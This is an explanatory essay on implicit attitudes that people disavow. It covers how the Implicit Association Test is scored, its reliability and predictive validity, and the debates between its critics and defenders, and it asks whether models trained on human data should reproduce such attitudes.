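# Should models trained on human behavior reproduce attitudes people hold implicitly but disavow?

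## What does it mean to hold an attitude implicitly and disavow it?

People sometimes react to a social group in ways they reject when asked about it. Psychologists call these reactions implicit attitudes or implicit biases, and since the late 1990s they have measured them largely with timed sorting tasks. Philosophers ask what these reactions show about the people who have them. The subject also matters for machine learning, because a model may be trained on records of people's reactions, their stated views, or both.

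The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) illustrates the conflict with a man named Frank. He believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home, yet he may distrust feedback from female co-workers or hire men over equally qualified women. Suppose Frank has twenty minutes to get through a pile of job applications, and he opens more of the men's than the women's. If a colleague asked him whether men deserve an advantage, he would sincerely say no.

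In psychology, an attitude is a tendency to evaluate something favorably or unfavorably. An explicit attitude is one that a person reports when asked. An implicit attitude is one that a researcher infers from automatic responses, such as how quickly a person sorts pictures. A stereotype is slightly different because it links a group with a trait rather than with good or bad. Frank may well have both, since he links men with careers and thinks less of what women tell him.

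A person endorses an attitude when they accept it, on reflection, as something to act on. They disavow an attitude when they sincerely reject it even though it shows in their responses. Someone can report an attitude without endorsing it. For example, a nervous flyer can describe her dread of planes in detail and still book the ticket because she thinks the dread is a bad guide. Denying an attitude is also different from disavowing it, because the denial may be insincere. A man who hides his preference for male colleagues from an interviewer still endorses that preference.

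Some people who disavow an attitude may well be concealing it. *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, by Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, reviews studies that compared people's automatic responses with their answers to direct questions. The two agreed well among people with little motivation to control prejudiced reactions, and hardly at all among people with strong motivation. Gawronski and his colleagues take this as a sign that some people know their biases and would rather not report them. But the strongly motivated group could also include people like Frank, who notice a reaction and reject it, and who would give the same answers on a questionnaire as people concealing a bias.

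### Automatic, outside awareness, or not endorsed

A response can be automatic, outside the person's awareness, or in conflict with what the person endorses. Discussions of implicit bias often conflate these three properties, though a response can have one without the others.

An automatic response may start without intention, resist control, take little effort or happen quickly, but it need not do all four. Ratliff and Smith (2024), in *The Implicit Association Test*, emphasize intention and control, meaning whether a person can decide to start a process and whether she can override it once it has started.

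When the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji introduced implicit attitudes in 1995, they described them as traces of past experience that people miss or misidentify when they introspect, and "unconscious bias" became a common synonym. Later evidence counts against the idea that people are unaware of these attitudes. In experiments by Adam Hahn and colleagues, described by Gawronski and colleagues, participants predicted their scores on tests of implicit attitudes toward several groups before taking them. The correlations between predicted and actual scores averaged more than 0.50, with medians around 0.65. Participants' predictions were about as accurate when they had no experience of such tests, and more accurate than they would have been if based only on ideas about people in general.

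Many people are nonetheless surprised by their own results. Gawronski and colleagues favor the explanation that participants and researchers use labels differently. Participants had a good sense of the pattern of their biases, but they drew the line between a "slight" and a "moderate" preference in a different place from the researchers, and no fact settles where that line should go.

Hahn's findings do not show whether people learn of their biases by looking inward or by drawing conclusions from their own past behavior. Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford (2017), in *What is implicit bias?*, distinguish awareness of a bias from awareness of its influence on a decision and awareness of its source. Frank might know that he warms to men faster but not realize that this kept a particular woman from getting an interview. Holroyd and colleagues also point out an awkward result of defining implicit bias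 by unawareness, which is that a bias would stop being implicit as soon as its owner learned of it. Gawronski and colleagues are willing to define it that way all the same, and they conclude that the usual tests do not capture it. That definition is defensible, but automatic reactions that people know about would then need another name.

Having an automatic preference is different from endorsing it. On the website where the public could take their test, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji reserved the word "prejudiced" for people who endorse or approve of negative attitudes and discrimination (*Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, 2003). They wrote that many people who show an automatic preference for White over Black faces are not prejudiced in this sense.

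To disavow an attitude, a person only has to reject it. Most people automatically prefer flowers to insects, but they don't disavow the preference because they have no objection to it. A smoker may plan his walk to the shop and know exactly why he is going, yet wish he didn't like cigarettes. He disavows his liking even though he is neither acting automatically nor unaware of anything relevant.

### How the Implicit Association Test works

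With an indirect measure, researchers infer a person's attitude from how they perform a task rather than from their answer to a question. Gawronski and colleagues list 21 such measures. The best known by far is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). By late 2023, visitors to the website of the research organization Project Implicit had completed it more than forty million times.

The test rests on a simple assumption: people sort things faster and with fewer mistakes when two categories that they associate closely share a response key. The sequence that Greenwald and colleagues give as standard has seven blocks. With faces of young and old people as the categories, it runs like this:

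| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Young faces | Old faces |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Young faces and pleasant words | Old faces and unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | Young faces and pleasant words | Old faces and unpleasant words |
| 5 | 20 | Old faces | Young faces |
| 6 | 20 | Old faces and pleasant words | Young faces and unpleasant words |
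| 7 | 40 | Old faces and pleasant words | Young faces and unpleasant words |

Participants learn the keys in blocks 1 and 2. In blocks 3 and 4, faces and words alternate, and participants have to keep both rules in mind. Block 5 swaps the sides of the faces, and blocks 6 and 7 repeat the combined task with the opposite pairing. Practice on the first pairing tends to slow people down on the second, which would distort the comparison if everyone did the pairings in the same order. Half the participants therefore start with the other pairing, and some versions add trials to block 5 to weaken the old habit.

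The score, known as D, uses only the four double blocks. The researcher discards any trial longer than 10 seconds, and drops any participant who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, which is too fast for real sorting. Errors cost time: in one version, the researcher replaces the time of each wrong answer with the average for that block plus 600 milliseconds. Writing M for the mean time in a block and SD for the standard deviation of all the trials in a pair of blocks taken together, the score is

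D = ½ × [(M6 − M3) / SD(3 and 6) + (M7 − M4) / SD(4 and 7)]

Suppose a participant averages 700 milliseconds when young faces share a key with pleasant words and 850 milliseconds when old faces do. The pooled standard deviation is 300 milliseconds, and the shorter and longer pairs of blocks give the same figures. The fraction for each pair is (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5, so their average, D, is also 0.5, in favor of the young.

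Dividing by the standard deviation matters because slow people tend to show larger gaps whatever is being compared. If a second participant takes twice as long throughout, with means of 1,400 and 1,700 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 600, the raw gap is 300 milliseconds instead of 150, but D is still 0.5. When Greenwald and colleagues compared scoring methods on data from four tests, scores from the older methods had average correlations with overall slowness of between 0.16 and 0.30. For the versions of D, the average correlation was close to zero.

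A score of 0.5 reflects only a comparison between two pairings, so it does not separate warmth toward the young from coldness toward the old. Someone who likes both groups but likes one more can get the same score as someone who dislikes both but dislikes one more. Some researchers have tried to extract a separate score for each group from the response times. Lane, Banaji and colleagues (2007) write in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* that this does not work, because even the separate scores matched people's reports of a relative preference better than their reports about a single group.

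The score also depends on how the task frames its categories. Lane and colleagues describe an experiment with Black athletes whom participants liked and White politicians whom they disliked. Participants showed a preference for the athletes when sorting the people by occupation, but for the politicians when sorting them by race. So it would be hasty to treat an IAT score as a fixed measure of how much someone likes particular individuals.

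Large collections of scores show a gap between automatic responses and stated views. Ratliff and Smith report that about 67 percent of visitors to the Project Implicit website have a score that favors White over Black people to some degree. When asked directly, people report biases in the same direction, but much weaker ones. In one review of more than 700,000 people who took the race test, the most common answer to a direct question about preference was "I have no preference", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

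The gap between implicit and stated attitudes varies widely by topic. In the data of Greenwald and colleagues, D correlated with stated attitudes at just under 0.8 for the presidential candidates George Bush and Al Gore, about 0.36 for race and about 0.17 for age. These correlations don't measure disavowal. A low correlation can come from noise in the test or from guarded answers, and nobody asked the participants whether they rejected the attitudes their response times suggested.

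### Three ways a model learns from people

The same distinction between reaction and stated view runs through the data that developers use to train models.

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each fragment of a word), and training software adjusts the model so that the writer's actual word becomes more probable. After training on an enormous quantity of text, the model can continue almost any document. The data record what people wrote, usually for a reader. If they include Frank's memos on fair hiring, the model learns to produce similar memos. But text can also reflect assumptions that its writer doesn't state. A writer who would never claim that engineers are men may still write "he" whenever an engineer comes up.

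Recommendation algorithms mostly learn by predicting the choices recorded in logs of what people opened, bought, watched or skipped. Suppose Frank opened 60 of 100 applications from men and 40 of 100 from equally qualified women. A program that predicts his clicks from the applicant's sex alone will fit those data best if it assigns a probability of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. The log doesn't record what Frank thinks about the difference.

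Developers also train models on ratings. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, or score each answer. Developers then train a second model to predict these judgments, and adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. This commonly happens in post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, when developers shape how it behaves. People give ratings on request, often with written guidelines, so a rating is closer to an explicit attitude than a click is. But raters are judging somebody else's work, so Frank could mark down a draft shortlist for favoring men and still favor them himself.

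The kind of data only loosely indicates the kind of attitude it reflects. People write angry posts in seconds but think for months before buying a house. A tired rater on her two-hundredth comparison may go by first impressions. To know which attitude a record reflects, a developer would need to know how long the person took and whether she was trying to give an answer she could defend.

### Real, one's own, and fit to act on

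Suppose a developer has Frank's memos, clicks and ratings, and they conflict. Whether the model should favor men depends on three questions, and many arguments about implicit bias go wrong by treating an answer to one as an answer to all three.

Frank's score may reflect a real, lasting tendency to favor men, or it may be a product of the task and the circumstances of the day. A single D of 0.5 cannot show which, because the same person's score often changes from one occasion to the next and psychologists still dispute how much the IAT reveals about an individual.

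Is an implicit attitude that a person disavows still his own? Lane and colleagues call implicit and explicit attitudes "equally authentic possessions of their holders" and deny that the Implicit Association Test (IAT) reveals a truer one. In *The associations in our heads belong to us*, Nosek and Hansen tested whether the IAT only measures what people know about their culture's preferences, using 158 samples with more than 100,000 participants. IAT scores were related to people's explicit attitudes, and those attitudes accounted for the link between the scores and cultural knowledge. This is decent evidence that the associations are more than cultural knowledge. It will not persuade someone who thinks a person's own attitudes are only the ones he would stand by. Theorists also disagree about whether the automatic and the considered response are two separate attitudes.

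Whether a model should act on it depends on what the model is for and who bears the consequences, and we can't learn either by measuring Frank.

The answers can differ in a single case. Suppose Frank's shortlists have favored men over equally qualified women at the same rate for five years. The tendency is real, whatever his IAT score. Frank rejects it, so it is not his own on the view that ties ownership to endorsement. His company now wants to forecast how many women will reach an interview if he keeps drawing up the shortlists, and a model without the tendency would get the number wrong. The company also wants software to draw up the shortlists for him. If that software reproduced his choices just as accurately, it would turn away women he believes he should interview.

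## Does the Implicit Association Test reveal an attitude of the individual?

Five years of lopsided shortlists would be strong evidence of Frank's attitude. An IAT score is weaker, and psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about how much weaker. If the score reflects his attitude, he should get a similar one when he retakes the test next month, and other indirect measures should roughly agree with it. People with high scores should also treat the two groups more unequally than people with low scores. It also matters whether Frank could have predicted his score, because the test became famous as a way to find attitudes that people can't report.

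### Stability over time

Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) note that implicit measures are often consistent within one sitting but inconsistent across sittings. A person's score on half of the trials often matches their score on the other half, but people who score high today may not score high again in a month.

One study followed more than 3,000 medical students, who took the race IAT in their first and fourth years of medical school and again in their second year of residency. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021), written by a persistent critic of the test, reports that scores from any two of these occasions correlated at between 0.37 and 0.40. The students' ratings of how warmly they felt toward each group correlated at between 0.43 and 0.52 across occasions.

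The students' tests agreed as well six years apart as they did closer together. If their attitudes had been drifting, the agreement should have weakened over time. Schimmack infers that each score combines a stable component with a lot of noise. On that reading, a retest correlation of 0.40 means that about 40 percent of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. Some of those differences may be in ability at this kind of sorting rather than in attitude, because the students' IAT scores correlated with one another at about 0.4 but with their warmth ratings at only 0.17 to 0.20.

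In 2021 the philosopher Edouard Machery listed several such "anomalies" in research with implicit measures and concluded that psychologists should give up the usual interpretation of the scores. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva reply that the findings are anomalous only for someone who treats a score as a pure measure of a fixed, unconscious trait. If responses depend on what comes to mind during the test, researchers should expect unstable scores. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it is incompatible with the popular idea that one sitting can uncover a lasting feature of Frank. The medical students' data also count a little against it. If passing circumstances had shifted their racial attitudes as a whole, IAT scores should have matched warmth ratings from the same day better than ratings from other years, but the same-day match was hardly any better.

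### Agreement with other indirect measures

In an evaluative priming task, a Black or White face appears briefly before a word, and the participant classifies the word as good or bad. Someone who prefers White people should classify good words faster after White faces. The IAT is meant to measure the same preference with a different task, so the two tests should rank people similarly.

The IAT agrees only loosely with other indirect measures of the same attitude. In a large dataset that Schimmack discusses, race IAT scores correlated slightly more strongly with people's own ratings on a questionnaire (0.31) than with evaluative priming, another indirect measure (0.24). The correlations were much stronger for politics (0.63 with self-ratings and 0.38 with priming) and very weak for self-esteem (0.13 and 0.02).

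Noise accounts for some of this. When two tests are unreliable, the correlation between their scores is lower than the correlation between whatever they measure:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If both tests had a reliability of 0.5, they would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.24 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.48, which is moderate but far below the 1 expected from two measures of the same thing.

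Differences in procedure could also lower the agreement. Laukenmann and Calanchini, in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures*, tested this with 372 people and three tasks on the stereotype of Black men as threatening. In one task, participants saw a face and then identified an object as a gun or a tool. In another, they decided whether to "shoot" a man who might be armed. The third was an IAT. The tasks normally differ in pictures, time limits and length, so the researchers aligned these features. They also used a statistical model to separate each person's ability to respond correctly from an automatic pull toward one answer. The ability estimates correlated highly across the tasks. The estimates of racial bias from the gun and shooting tasks correlated moderately with each other, but not with those from the IAT.

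Laukenmann and Calanchini conclude that each task reflects a specific aspect of the stereotype. They may be right, but then "Frank's implicit bias" doesn't refer to a single quantity, and a developer who wanted to reproduce it would have to specify which task.

Agreement is not a perfect standard either, because two tests can agree on something irrelevant. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures of Bias and Prejudice* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) therefore compared how well four indirect measures predicted 250 other outcomes, such as support for policies and past contact with a group, among more than 100,000 volunteers. The best predictor was a single-category IAT, which measures associations with only the stigmatized group. The standard IAT also measures associations with the other group, and these seem to have weakened its predictions. However,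 all 250 outcomes were self-reports, and predicting behavior is a harder test.

### Prediction of behavior

Three large reviews have pooled studies that compare IAT scores with behavior, and the average correlation fell with each review. In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports with 14,900 participants. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with behavior, judgments or bodily responses. Self-reports averaged 0.36, but their correlation varied much more by topic and was lower where people had reason to manage the impression they made. In the 32 samples about interracial behavior, the IAT predicted better than self-reports.

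Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, looked only at race and ethnicity and found an average correlation of about 0.15. They concluded that the test gives little insight into who will discriminate against whom.

The gap has two main causes. The earlier review covered politics and consumer choices as well as prejudice, and on those topics people's automatic and stated preferences tend to coincide. Greenwald and colleagues found that both kinds of measure predicted better when they agreed with each other. The reviewers also chose their data differently. In their reply, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) pointed out that Oswald's team had included many correlations that researchers had no theoretical reason to expect. Excluding those correlations makes the test of the theory fairer but gives reviewers more discretion over which results to count,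 so neither policy is clearly right.

The largest review, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), includes 217 reports with 36,071 participants and covers gender, age, sexuality, religion and medical conditions as well as race. Its inclusion rules were lenient enough to admit a study relating racial attitudes to tobacco use. Kurdi and colleagues also asked 183 researchers for necessary figures missing from their reports, and 134 provided them.

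They thought any single average would mislead because the results varied so much. They estimated that most correlations in this area would fall between −0.14 and 0.32. Thirteen correlations from studies with the most favorable design features averaged 0.37, while six from studies without them averaged 0.02. One such feature was measuring behavior as a comparison. The IAT compares two groups, so it should predict the difference between a person's donations to a White and a Black student group better than it predicts donations to either group alone.

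The 0.37 calls for some caution because another favorable feature was that the researchers had set out to study this correlation, which gave them more reason to report one when they found it. Kurdi and colleagues compared published with unpublished results and found no sign of this problem, but thirteen correlations are not many.

They also estimated how well each measure predicts behavior when the other is held constant. After correcting for unreliability, the coefficient was 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for explicit ones. Only a fifth of the studies had reported how reliable their implicit measure was, so the team had to fill in plausible values for the rest. Schimmack squares the 0.14 to conclude that the IAT explains 2 percent of the differences in behavior, a figure that assumes a perfectly reliable IAT, which doesn't exist.

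Suppose Implicit Association Test scores and discrimination both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.15. About 55 percent of people with above-average scores would discriminate more than average, compared with 45 percent of those with below-average scores. A score is therefore nearly useless for judging one person. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that effects of this size can still matter to society, because they may affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

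That argument works only if the attitudes cause the behavior. Fuller, in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, thinks the reviews support a consequential correlation, but notes that this does not entail causation. Frank's upbringing might have produced both his reaction times and his hiring habits without the first influencing the second.

Individual studies differ on whether IAT scores predict behavior. Kurdi and colleagues describe work by Agerström and Rooth in which hiring managers' automatic stereotypes about obese people predicted discrimination in real recruitment in Sweden. PsyPost's *Common test of implicit racial bias fails to predict prosocial behavior* describes an experiment in which 456 people could share money with another person, and their IAT scores were unrelated to racial bias in how much they gave. Neither result is strong evidence. If the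 true correlation is near 0.1, a study of 456 people will often fail to detect it.

### A joint study by critics and defenders

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and publish whatever they find. The study had 2,114 White American participants. Its researchers came from both camps and included Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the 2009 review, and Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the critical review. In a later chapter, Mitchell and Tetlock (2018) had argued that the research on implicit prejudice could not support the uses people were making of it.

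The study used four indirect measures of racial attitudes: the standard IAT, a single-category IAT with only Black faces, an evaluative priming task and the affect misattribution procedure. In the affect misattribution procedure, participants see a face and then judge how pleasant an unfamiliar symbol is, and their reaction to the face can influence that judgment. The study also used four self-report measures, including a symbolic racism scale and questions from the American National Election Studies, and four laboratory-style tasks that measure discrimination. Two of these tasks were economic games, in which researchers can measure discrimination by comparing how people treat Black and White partners. In a trust game, a player decides how much money to give a partner who may or may not return some of it. In an ultimatum game, two players have to agree on how to split a sum.

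Any one of these twelve scores contains a lot of error, so Axt and colleagues used structural equation modeling. The method treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score = loading × underlying factor + everything specific to that task

Software estimates the factor, which nobody observes directly, and the loadings from the correlations among the four tasks, because whatever the tasks share is unlikely to be the random error of any one of them. The team could then test how well two of the factors, implicit attitude and explicit attitude, predicted the third, discrimination. They also repeated the analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices to check that the answer didn't depend on any single choice.

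Self-reports explained about 45 percent of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about 2.5 percent beyond that. There was some evidence that the indirect measures predicted discrimination better among people who scored low on executive function (the ability to control one's own thinking) and among people with little motivation to control prejudice.

These percentages are for the factors, and a raw IAT score accounts for less. On his blog, Schimmack quotes its correlations with the four behavioral tasks as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, so it accounted for at most 2 percent of the variation in any one task. The correlations are low partly because the tasks were not very reliable.

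The collaborators agreed on the numbers but did not settle how to interpret them. An optimist can say that reaction times predicted discrimination in a large sample, even after accounting for people's own statements and even though they have no obvious connection to splitting money. A pessimist can reply that reaction times improved the prediction only a tiny amount, and that asking people what they thought worked many times better. The collaborators all want to see next whether the results extend to organizations where people have to answer for their decisions.

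The 45 percent may be the more surprising number. Researchers often use indirect measures because they think people won't or can't report their prejudices, but here people's reports were by far the best predictor of their behavior. The setting may have helped, since nobody's job was at stake in these games. A manager who expects an audit has more reason to watch both his answers and his conduct.

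### Does the 2.5 percent come from a separate attitude?

Schimmack accepts that the effect is small but doubts that it belongs to a distinct implicit attitude. In Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), he notes that the priming task loaded 0.08 on the implicit factor and the affect misattribution procedure 0.25, so the factor consisted mostly of what the two IATs had in common. But the two IATs are nearly the same task, so people may score similarly on both for reasons unrelated to race. The published model ruled this out by assuming that only the attitude connected them.

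Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* compares the measures to thermometers. Two left in the sun will agree with each other better than with a third in the shade, but both will be wrong. If the IAT were a much purer measure of the attitude than the affect misattribution procedure, it should also predict behavior better, but it didn't. The affect misattribution procedure's correlations with the four tasks were 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12. This is good evidence that the high loadings of the two IATs are partly due to their similarity.

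The estimated correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes depends on the model's assumptions. The published model put it at 0.41, but the estimate rose to 0.74, with a 95 percent interval from 0.56 to 0.92, when Schimmack assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid. He also found that a model with a single attitude fitted the data very well once he allowed for extra overlap between similar tasks. This shows that one attitude could have produced the data, but it doesn't rule out two, and his interval for the correlation excludes 1, the value expected if the two attitudes were identical.

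Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, objects on different grounds. He simulated 1,000 people who each had only one attitude influencing their behavior, and gave them two imperfect tests of it. When he used both tests to predict behavior, each appeared to contribute something of its own, with coefficients of 0.19 and 0.10. Such a result therefore doesn't show that the tests measure two different attitudes.

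Axt and colleagues used factors instead of raw scores, which removes the random error that creates the illusion in this simulation. But a similar worry remains, because the implicit and explicit factors might both partly reflect one general attitude, and that attitude might be what drives behavior. So Feraco added a general factor to the published model. The part specific to implicit measures then had a coefficient of 0.09, which was not statistically significant, and he concluded that their added value had disappeared.

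That conclusion is too strong. The data contain three correlations among the three original factors, and Feraco's model, as he writes it out, estimates five coefficients from them: two that connect the general attitude to the implicit and explicit factors, and three that lead to discrimination. Many sets of values reproduce these correlations. In one of them, the general attitude has no effect and the implicit coefficient is the published one, about 0.16. Unless he added a further constraint, his estimates fit the data no better than that set does.

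Defenders of the test have replied to an earlier round of Schimmack's argument, but the exchange settled little. Vianello and Bar-Anan modeled the same data as Schimmack and found that implicit racial attitudes predicted interracial contact beyond what self-reports did, with a coefficient of −0.12. In Schimmack's model the coefficient was 0.09, in the opposite direction and indistinguishable from zero. Replies to the 2026 study appear below one of his posts under the names of Brian Nosek, Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, but an AI system wrote them, as the post's comments disclose.

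In all of these models, anything the indirect measures add to self-reports is small, though the models differ in whether it is called a second attitude.

### Can people predict their own scores?

Hahn and colleagues (2014) found that people can predict their IAT results, and the finding has held up well. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, combined 17 exact replications. Participants predicted the pattern of their results in every one, with an average correlation of 0.56 after correcting for error. The correlation was higher in laboratories (0.61) than online (0.37). Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 studies, so replications by skeptics would still be useful.

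These correlations are within persons, so a participant who correctly expects a stronger preference on the age test than on the race test counts as accurate even if she doesn't know how she compares with other people. Goedderz (2023) notes that the same participants systematically underestimated their scores.

People may still predict their implicit scores accurately by inferring them from their past behavior rather than by introspection. The experiments in *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* were designed to prevent such inference. They created new attitudes in the laboratory and pushed participants' implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions, so that their stated opinion of a target was no guide to their implicit score. Participants' predictions either were unrelated to their actual scores or had only limited accuracy.

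So people may learn about their automatic reactions in much the way an observant friend would. Even so, the replications are evidence for the test. Nobody can predict random noise, so participants' success in predicting their scores means that the scores contain some information about them. It also means that much of this information was available without the test.

### What one score says about one person

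The standard error of measurement expresses how far a person's score is likely to be from the average they would get over many sittings. Its formula is

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose IAT scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.5, which is a little better than the medical students' results. The standard error is then 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.55, in each direction. If Frank scores 0.5 in favor of men, his interval runs from −0.05 to 1.05.

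Project Implicit used to tell visitors that a score of 0.15 showed a slight preference, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. It would have told Frank that his preference was moderate, although his interval includes scores in all three categories and scores that show a very slight preference for women.

Knowing how other people score narrows the estimate of Frank's long-run average. If the average in his population is 0.3, an unusually high score is more likely to be partly luck, and the best estimate for him moves halfway back to the average, from 0.5 to 0.4. Assuming a bell curve, his long-run average then has about a 50 percent chance of falling in the moderate range, so the label would be wrong about half the time. The chance that his average is lower is 40 percent, and the chance that it is higher is 10 percent.

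Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated the uncertainty from real data. They took each person's own trials, redrew them at random 2,000 times and recorded how much the score changed. For the race IAT, they calculated these intervals at Project Implicit's thresholds:

| Score (D) | Project Implicit's former label | 95 percent interval |
|---:|---|---|
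| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Slight | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong | 0.36 to 0.94 |

The intervals are narrower than Frank's because resampling the trials of one sitting captures only the noise within that sitting, not changes from one day to the next. Even so, a score has to reach about 0.35 before anyone can be confident that the person has any preference. The IAT distinguished between individuals more precisely than the other five measures Cummins and Hussey compared. They welcome the changes Project Implicit has since made to its feedback.

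If the errors on different days are independent, averaging four sittings raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and cuts the standard error from 0.28 to 0.14. But few people take the test four times, and averaging doesn't remove the effect of a person's skill at sorting, which influences the score at every sitting.

Random errors largely cancel out in a group average. Suppose 400 employees of Frank's company take the test once and average 0.30. The standard error of that average is 0.4 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.02, so the interval is 0.26 to 0.34. If 400 people at another company average 0.38, the difference is unlikely to be chance, even though nobody could confidently label most of the 800 individuals.

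This is why defenders of the test now rely on averages. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, cite robust associations between a region's average race bias and socially significant outcomes there. These associations are informative about places, but regions differ in many other ways, and an average for Frank's town does not measure Frank's own attitude. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that affect everyone alike. If the task makes most people slower with one pairing for reasons unrelated to preference, the average will still include that effect even if a million people take the test.

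A reliable average also doesn't show how much of an inequality the attitudes explain. In *Do IAT Scores Explain Racial Gaps* (2019), Jussim and colleagues argue that IAT scores can explain only the part of racial gaps that other causes don't, which they think is "probably not much". They still think psychologists should keep the test and study it further.

### No attitude, or a hidden one?

The weak correlations with behavior don't show that there is no implicit attitude to find, as some critics conclude. Suppose an attitude truly correlates with discrimination at 0.30, the test of the attitude has a reliability of 0.5, and the measure of discrimination has a reliability of 0.3. By the formula for noisy tests, a researcher would observe a correlation of only about 0.12. A real attitude may also have little chance to affect anything. If Frank's company removed names from its applications,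 he would still have his reaction to women's names, but it would stop influencing his shortlists.

But noise can't explain every weak result. Axt and colleagues corrected for it in both the IAT and the measures of behavior, and still found a small effect. For behavior like that in their tasks, it is hard to argue that a powerful implicit attitude lies behind the weak correlations. The evidence supports the more limited conclusion that someone who already has Frank's honest answers to a good questionnaire will learn little more about his conduct from his IAT score. Schimmack's position is similar. He doesn't deny that people have racial biases, but thinks the test is a noisy measure of biases they could mostly report.

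The opposite mistake is to take a high score as proof of a hidden attitude. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht did this as a doctoral student in 1998. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, he writes that he took the test in his adviser's office, found it much harder to pair Black faces with positive words, and decided on the spot that he was a racist.

Difficulty on the test reveals a person's attitude only if it is more than the noise of one sitting and comes from a negative evaluation. It could have other causes. The "bad" words in some versions of the test include "pain" and "hatred", and a person who thinks of Black Americans mainly as victims of injustice might connect them with such words out of sympathy. *Decoupling the Conflicting Evaluative Meanings in Automatically Activated Race-Based Associations* (2023) describes an attempt to separate sympathy from negative evaluation by giving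 people a second test, in which they sorted the same kinds of faces with words about oppression and privilege. If knowledge of oppression raises scores on the ordinary test, the higher scores will be most misleading about people who care about equality.

To reveal an attitude, the test would also have to detect one that was hidden from the person. But Inzlicht noticed his difficulty while he was sorting, before he saw a score, and most participants in Hahn's studies could predict their results fairly well. A high score gives Frank a reason to count whom he has shortlisted. That count would be much better evidence about his hiring than taking the test again.

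## Are the automatic and the considered response two attitudes or one?

Frank opens an application from an engineer named Elena. Within seconds he feels doubtful about her and moves on to the next file. When a colleague later asks about her, Frank rereads her record, compares it with those of the men on his shortlist, and says sincerely that she is as good as any of them.

Frank has evaluated the same person in two ways in one afternoon. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether this requires two attitudes or one. Their theories also differ on how he would respond to a good argument, whether his first reaction would fade over the years, and what he would do if he had ten seconds to decide.

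Dual-process theories separate fast, automatic processes from slow, deliberate ones. But two processes don't require two attitudes, because a person can draw on the same attitude in both.

### One attitude, with a chance to correct it

In 1990, the psychologist Russell Fazio proposed the MODE model, short for motivation and opportunity as determinants of how attitudes guide behavior. *The MODE model* (Fazio and Olson, 2013) describes an attitude as an association in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. Encountering the object can automatically activate the evaluation, which then influences what the person notices.

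In Frank's case, Elena's name activates a mildly negative evaluation of women as engineers. A gap in her career then looks like a lack of commitment, though he might have overlooked the same gap in a man's. To correct for this, Frank needs a reason to make the effort and enough time and energy. He lacks the time while he is rushing through the pile. When his colleague asks, he has all three, so he checks the record and gives a fairer answer. That answer combines his wish to be fair with the same negative evaluation, which is his only attitude toward women engineers.

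Correction of this kind would explain why automatic responses and direct answers agree mainly among people with little motivation to control prejudice. In a 1995 study that compared a priming task with a questionnaire about race, Fazio and colleagues also found signs of overcorrection. Among people concerned about acting prejudiced, those with negative automatic reactions gave less prejudiced answers than those with positive ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a questionnaire only measures a separate, considered attitude, because the answers still depended on the automatic reaction, but in the opposite direction.

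The model's clearest prediction is about time pressure. Sanbonmatsu and Fazio told participants about two department stores, one better overall and the other with a better camera department, and asked where they would buy a camera. Participants were more likely to pick the store with the better cameras only if they both expected to explain their choice in public and had enough time. Ranganath, Smith and Nosek later found that people's self-reports agreed with indirect measures only when they had to answer very quickly. Loersch and colleagues found similar agreement in people who had been drinking alcohol. Fazio and Olson acknowledge that they pursued this part of the model less vigorously than the part about motivation, so much of the evidence comes from other laboratories, which makes it more convincing.

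According to the MODE model, people can form attitudes by reasoning as well as by experience, so a good argument could in principle change Frank's first reaction. Until that happens, the reaction should keep showing in behavior he can't constantly monitor. Towles-Schwen and Fazio followed White students whom a university had randomly assigned a Black roommate. The more automatic racial bias the White students showed on a priming task, the more likely the roommates were to stop living together.

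### A new attitude on top of an old one

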